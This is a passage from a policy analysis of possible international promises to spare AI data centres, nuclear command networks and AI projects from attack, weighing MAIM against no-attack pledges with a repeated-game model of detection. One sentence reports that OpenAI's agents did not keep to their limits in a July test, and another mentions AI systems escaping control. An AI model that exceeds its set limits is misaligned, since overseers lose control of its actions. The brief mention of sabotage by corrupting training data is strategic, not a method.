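The table shows whether each of four promises, ordered from narrow to broad, would forbid the same set of acts. A "no" means only that the promise doesn't forbid the act, which may still be illegal for other reasons.

| Does this promise forbid it? | Hackers blind a missile-warning satellite | Hackers stop the cooling at the Arizona data centre | A missile hits the Arizona data centre | A spy copies files from the protected systems |
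|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cyber operations against nuclear command and control | Yes | Only if the site serves nuclear command | No | Yes, in the strictest version |
| No attacks on listed civilian data centres | No | Only if the site is on the list | Only if the site is on the list | No |
| No physical strikes on AI facilities | No | No | Yes | No |
| No sabotage of AI development | No | Yes | Yes | No |

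The promise about nuclear command has the most detailed plan. American, British and Russian experts from outside government worked on it until the end of 2021, in talks run by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit. NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) describes the plan. The United States and Russia would stay out of each other's nuclear weapons, warning systems and command networks, in peacetime and in periods of tension, and would leave the suppliers of these systems alone. The plan is relevant to AI because armed forces may build machine-learning software into these systems, and NTI counts tampering with such software among the dangers.

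The experts would ban spying on these systems too, since a country that found a data-gathering tool in its warning network might mistake it for code planted to sabotage the network later. They argue that neither side would lose much, because information stolen from these systems would rarely be decisive. Intelligence agencies would surely dispute that, since those networks may hold some of the best evidence that a rival is not about to launch.

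NTI also recommends that governments require any cyber operation that might disrupt another country's nuclear deterrent to be approved by whoever can order the use of nuclear weapons, which in the United States means the president. Each government could adopt this rule alone. A president is more likely than an officer to consider how Russia would interpret an intrusion into its radar network, which the officer may see mainly as a useful point of access. The rule works only if the officer knows that the radar has a nuclear role, which isn't always obvious when systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

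RSIS's *NC3 Satellites and Strategic Stability*, a December 2025 article by Simon Cleobury and Maÿlis Mennesson, proposes a smaller step, in which the United States, Russia and China would declare that they won't target the satellites that serve nuclear command and warning. Cleobury and Mennesson expect Beijing to object that the United States has the most such satellites and so would gain the most. China might therefore want a wider package that also limits testing weapons against satellites. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a good precedent, because Washington and Moscow promised in it not to interfere with the satellites each used to check the other's compliance. But a promise between governments wouldn't bind non-state groups, which the European Leadership Network's *Networks Statement on Nuclear Fail Safe* (2026) warns can now disrupt these systems as well.

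No government has publicly proposed a list of protected civilian data centres. The lists of nuclear sites that India and Pakistan exchange every year offer a model for one. SMEX, a digital rights group, wants governments, operators and the companies that lease space to take precautions so that data centres don't become targets.

A ban on physical strikes alone would be the easiest to check, because a missile leaves a crater and usually a radar track. It would also remove the most violent step on MAIM's escalation ladder. But the UN Charter already forbids such strikes in peacetime, and armies at war have shown little interest in giving them up. American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March 2026, days after Iran hit Amazon data centres (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026, *In the Line of Fire*). A ban on strikes might also steer governments towards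 hacking, where the attacker is harder to identify.

Mazarr suggests the broadest promise, a formal commitment by the United States and China not to pre-empt each other's AI progress. Washington could make this official doctrine and back it with some openness about its own posture. Spying would continue, and Mazarr wants more of it, partly to detect AI systems that have escaped control. CNAS recommends nearly the opposite for American policy. It advises Washington to study when to intervene against a Chinese AGI project and to prepare to steal the technology if China builds AGI first.

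So the narrowest promise has the strictest rule on spying. This makes sense because an intruder in a launch system can frighten a government into using nuclear weapons, while an intruder at an AI company mostly threatens the company's lead.

### What has China proposed?

China's proposals are broader and vaguer, and none of the public ones seems to single out AI data centres. Its Global Initiative on Data Security, launched in 2020, asks states not to use technology to damage other countries' critical infrastructure or steal important data from it. Tsinghua CISS worries that governments will increasingly mistake AI failures for hostile acts, but its recommended remedy is to keep communication channels open.

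China has made one broad no-attack promise, in a May 2015 agreement with Russia that neither would carry out computer attacks on the other's information resources. The press called it a cyber non-aggression pact. Ten years later the *New York Times* reported that groups linked to the Chinese government had repeatedly hacked Russian companies and agencies since 2022, apparently to steal military secrets. There is no public sign that China has sabotaged Russian networks. The case suggests that a general promise won't stop even friendly governments from spying on each other. It is weak evidence about whether such a promise prevents sabotage, since China had no obvious reason to sabotage Russia anyway.

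### MAIM's own safety measures

The 2025 paper that introduced MAIM doesn't try to ban attacks. It tries to make them less dangerous, in four main ways.

States would first make the escalation ladder clear to each other, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. Barnett and Scher add that the ladder should have no large jumps in severity and should include clear ways to de-escalate. This would help with open attacks but less with covert sabotage, because a government can't announce a covert operation and keep it covert. It can at most say in advance which projects would provoke one.

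The paper also recommends building large AI data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. A strike would then kill fewer people, but it would also be easier to order. A Chinese leader who would never bomb central Phoenix might consider bombing a lone building in the desert, and military lawyers would raise fewer objections. Remote sites are a good idea if strikes will happen anyway, but they weaken one reason not to strike.

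Inspection is the most ambitious measure. AI software would examine a rival's project and report only whether the project obeyed the agreed rules, to protect trade secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja call early work on such methods promising, and also mention ways to verify where AI chips are. Each government would still have to believe that the other hadn't tampered with the inspection software, and both now employ many people with the skills to do so.

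Finally, the paper separates projects that could upset the balance of power from ordinary AI services, which states would leave alone. This is already a kind of no-attack promise, and it's the part of MAIM that a critic could most easily accept. But the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions in the afternoon and run automated AI research at night, and the building looks the same from outside.

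### Must AI projects stay open to attack?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that inspections and an agreement are possible only if AI projects remain vulnerable to sabotage. They think rivals would panic if a state hid its superintelligence project behind heavy defences, so they advise against protecting AI development in ways that look like a drastic escalation. They think the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspectors, which goodwill alone would not. The threat would later give an agreement some force, because a state that broke the rules would lose its project. On this view, a government that promises not to use sabotage gives up its leverage before negotiations start. They also argue that a bid for total dominance is itself aggression, which makes sabotage a form of self-defence.

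Mazarr objects that MAIM asks both countries to keep a first strike ready. He would start instead with a promise not to attack each other's AI systems, and add openness, better intelligence and well-protected data centres so that neither country feels it has to act quickly.

Mazarr concedes that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. A promise would also be weakest when one side appeared to be months from a decisive lead, which is when it would matter most. Mazarr replies that such a moment is unlikely to come, but a leader who disagreed would have no reason to feel bound by the promise.

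But the threat of sabotage may not produce openness either. After an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in July 2020, Iran blamed sabotage and began building a replacement inside a nearby mountain. A state that expects attacks on its AI projects may also move them to protected sites, and Barnett and Scher ask whether sabotage could be repeated once defenders had learned from the early attempts. If defenders learned quickly, early attacks would eliminate the threat of further sabotage, which MAIM depends on.

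The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows that vulnerability and a no-attack promise can go together. It limited missile defences, so the United States and the Soviet Union both stayed open to retaliation, and it protected the satellites each used to watch the other. The two are harder to combine for AI, because Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on data centres staying vulnerable, and a no-attack promise would protect those same data centres.

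As a compromise, each government could promise not to sabotage any AI project that accepted inspection and stayed within agreed limits. A project that shut inspectors out would lose this protection. This would keep the pressure to open up that Hendrycks and Khoja want, while giving projects that comply the safety that Mazarr wants. The weakness is that a government could treat the lapse of the promise as permission to attack, which international law doesn't give it. The agreement could at least require several months' notice before protection ended, so that a single dispute over access didn't lead to sabotage the same week.

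Barnett and Scher's ideas suggest a different bargain, in which states give up secrecy instead of safety. They ask whether countries could ban data centres in bunkers or on submarines, and whether tracking every AI chip from an early date would make a hidden project less likely. Their analysis focuses on "breakout time", the time a state needs to advance secretly past the permitted level. If breakout takes twelve months and rivals need six months to respond, they can act in time if they notice the project within four months, but not if noticing takes eight. Under a no-sabotage promise, rivals would have to use something milder than an attack, such as economic pressure or speeding up their own work, and those responses might take longer than six months.

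*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes the most far-reaching proposal. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used to train AI and check compliance by tracking chips and how their owners use them. If nobody could race to build superintelligence, much of the motive for sabotage would disappear. That would resolve the conflict between MAIM and a no-attack promise, but it would require both governments to limit the technology they are competing over. The conditional promise requires a smaller concession, though it too depends on inspections that don't exist yet.

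### Which buildings would be off limits?

Data centres that serve both armies and civilians would be the hardest to classify. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) puts this problem first. Hickey and colleagues write that cloud companies often separate military and civilian data with access controls and virtual partitions, but handle both on the same physical machines. A missile strike on those machines would affect both. The four lawyers suggest separating or at least labelling military work, but say that full separation may not be feasible yet for many companies.

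India and Pakistan avoided this problem by agreeing not to attack each other's nuclear sites, whether civilian or military. A similar agreement could list data centres regardless of who uses them. But an attack on any nuclear site can spread radiation, which gives both countries a reason to spare all of them. Attacking a data centre carries no such risk, and an army could shield its targeting software by keeping it in a protected one.

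Governments could require armies to stay out of listed buildings, which would again require inspection. Or they could limit the promise to peacetime and crises, as NTI does for nuclear command, and let the law of armed conflict apply once war begins. The second option looks much easier to negotiate, since an army gives up little by sparing buildings it has no right to attack in peacetime. It would still cover the Arizona case, which falls short of war.

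A list of large data centres would probably give an enemy little help in finding targets. Iranian news agencies published a list of dozens of technology sites in the region, which they called "enemy technology infrastructure", without any help from the owners. A government does need to hide which building trains the newest model and which company made its cooling controllers, but a list of coordinates needn't include either.

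Gaps in the list are harder to deal with. The Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) says India and Pakistan exchange "at least a set" of their sites, which allows for omissions. If China listed forty data centres and American satellites showed forty-one, the unlisted one would attract a lot of attention. That might discourage secret projects, but it might also help the other side's saboteurs choose a target.

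Satellites are a harder case because, as Cleobury and Mennesson note, states don't officially identify many of those that serve nuclear command. A government that named them would tell its enemy which ones to destroy first if the promise failed. It could instead describe them by function, for example as satellites that warn of missile launches, though this would lead to some argument about which ones qualify.

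Marking protected systems could partly replace listing them. The International Committee of the Red Cross is developing a "digital emblem", a marker that software can read and that would identify a hospital's computers as protected, as a red cross on the roof does for the building. Hickey and colleagues report that engineers announced a prototype in July 2026, but doubt that the emblem will solve the problem of shared data centres. The emblem can't stop an attacker who means to hit a hospital. It might be more useful against accidents, because a developer could train an AI agent to stay away from any system that carries it. But the agent might not obey, given that OpenAI's agents did not keep to the limits on their July test.

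### How would anyone know about a breach?

Nuclear weapons inspectors have been able to rely on physical measurements. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Researchers can't yet look inside a model and produce evidence of danger that every expert would accept. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that confidence-building measures may have to come before limits. R Street Institute is more pessimistic, arguing that an AI programme that obeys a treaty looks just like one that breaks it, so countries that comply would fall behind those that cheat.

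That objection is strong against limits on AI research, but it only partly applies to a promise not to attack. Detecting a breach would not require judging how capable a rival's model is. The evidence would be in the victim's own data centre, where its engineers could search for as long as they like without the help of foreign inspectors.

Engineers may still not find the sabotage. A saboteur can corrupt a little of the training data so that the model turns out slightly worse than its developers had hoped. This is harder to notice than stopping the cooling, because AI developers often get disappointing results without sabotage. Because the promise would permit spying, finding a Chinese intruder in the network wouldn't prove a breach either. The engineers would have to show that the intruder had changed something.

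NTI's proposed ban on spying in nuclear networks makes that rule much simpler, since any intrusion is a violation, but the experts who proposed it warn that reliable verification may be impossible. They point to research on monitoring, and to public commitments that would be useful even without verification. Washington and Moscow have also failed at much simpler arrangements. In June 2000 their presidents agreed to open a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would share missile-warning data day and night. The centre never opened despite more than a decade of work, partly because the two governments couldn't agree on who would pay taxes and who would be liable for damage.

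Nuclear powers could not rely on each other's past behaviour in place of verification. CNAS (2026) favours talks with China on military AI but acknowledges that Beijing's record on the 2015 cyber agreement is a reason for vigilance.

### What slow detection does to a promise

A repeated game shows how much the speed of detection matters. Suppose each government gets *R* per round while both keep the promise. If one cheats, it gets a larger amount, *T*, per round for the *k* rounds it takes the other to find out. The promise then collapses for good, and each gets *P* per round, which is less than *R*. As in the earlier game of sabotage, the discount factor *w* is the weight a government gives each round relative to the one before.

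Keeping the promise forever is worth *R*/(1 − *w*). Cheating brings *T* for *k* rounds and *P* afterwards, which adds up to [*T*(1 − *w*ᵏ) + *Pw*ᵏ]/(1 − *w*). The promise holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second:

*R* ≥ *T*(1 − *w*ᵏ) + *Pw*ᵏ

Rearranging gives

*w*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. The government then needs at least this much patience:

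| Rounds before detection (*k*) | Smallest *w* at which the promise holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

The left-hand side, *w*ᵏ, is the weight a government gives today to the round in which its punishment begins. With these payoffs, it will keep its word only if it cares at least half as much about that round as about the present one. Suppose a round is a year and leaders value each year at 80 per cent of the one before. They will keep their word if the other side catches cheats within three years, because 0.8³ is 0.51, but they will cheat if it takes four, because 0.8⁴ is 0.41. Volt Typhoon's hackers kept access to some American networks for at least five years. Sabotage should be discovered sooner than that because it breaks something, but only if the victim realises that the damage was deliberate.

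The formula also applies to the dispute over vulnerability. If well-protected data centres reduce the gain from sabotage, so that *T* falls from 5 to 4, the threshold drops to one third, and the same leaders will keep the promise even if detection takes four years. Protection and a promise therefore support each other, as Mazarr's plan assumes, while keeping AI projects vulnerable, as MAIM requires, makes cheating more tempting. Fear of the consequences also helps, since leaders who expect a breakdown to be much worse, at −5, will hold back even when detection takes seven years.

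The model's biggest omission is false alarms, since cooling plants can fail without being attacked. If each round carries a one-in-ten chance that an innocent failure convinces the victim its rival has cheated, and the promise then collapses for good, the promise has only about a 12 per cent chance of lasting 20 rounds, even if nobody ever cheats. Governments could forgive a first apparent breach, or ask about it before responding, but more forgiveness would also do less to deter real cheating.

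The model also treats each government as one player with one memory. In reality, a cyber unit may break a promise that its president meant to keep, and a third country may fake a breach to set the other two against each other. The payoffs also change from year to year. The gain from sabotage could rise steeply if a rival seemed close to a decisive lead, and a successful saboteur might by then be too strong to punish.

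Timing may be an even larger problem. Because the promise would still allow spying, a government could spend ten years quietly gaining access to a rival's data centres without breaking its word, then attack them all in a single night at the start of a war. The victim would detect the breach at once (*k* = 1), but the threat of ending the agreement would no longer deter anyone.
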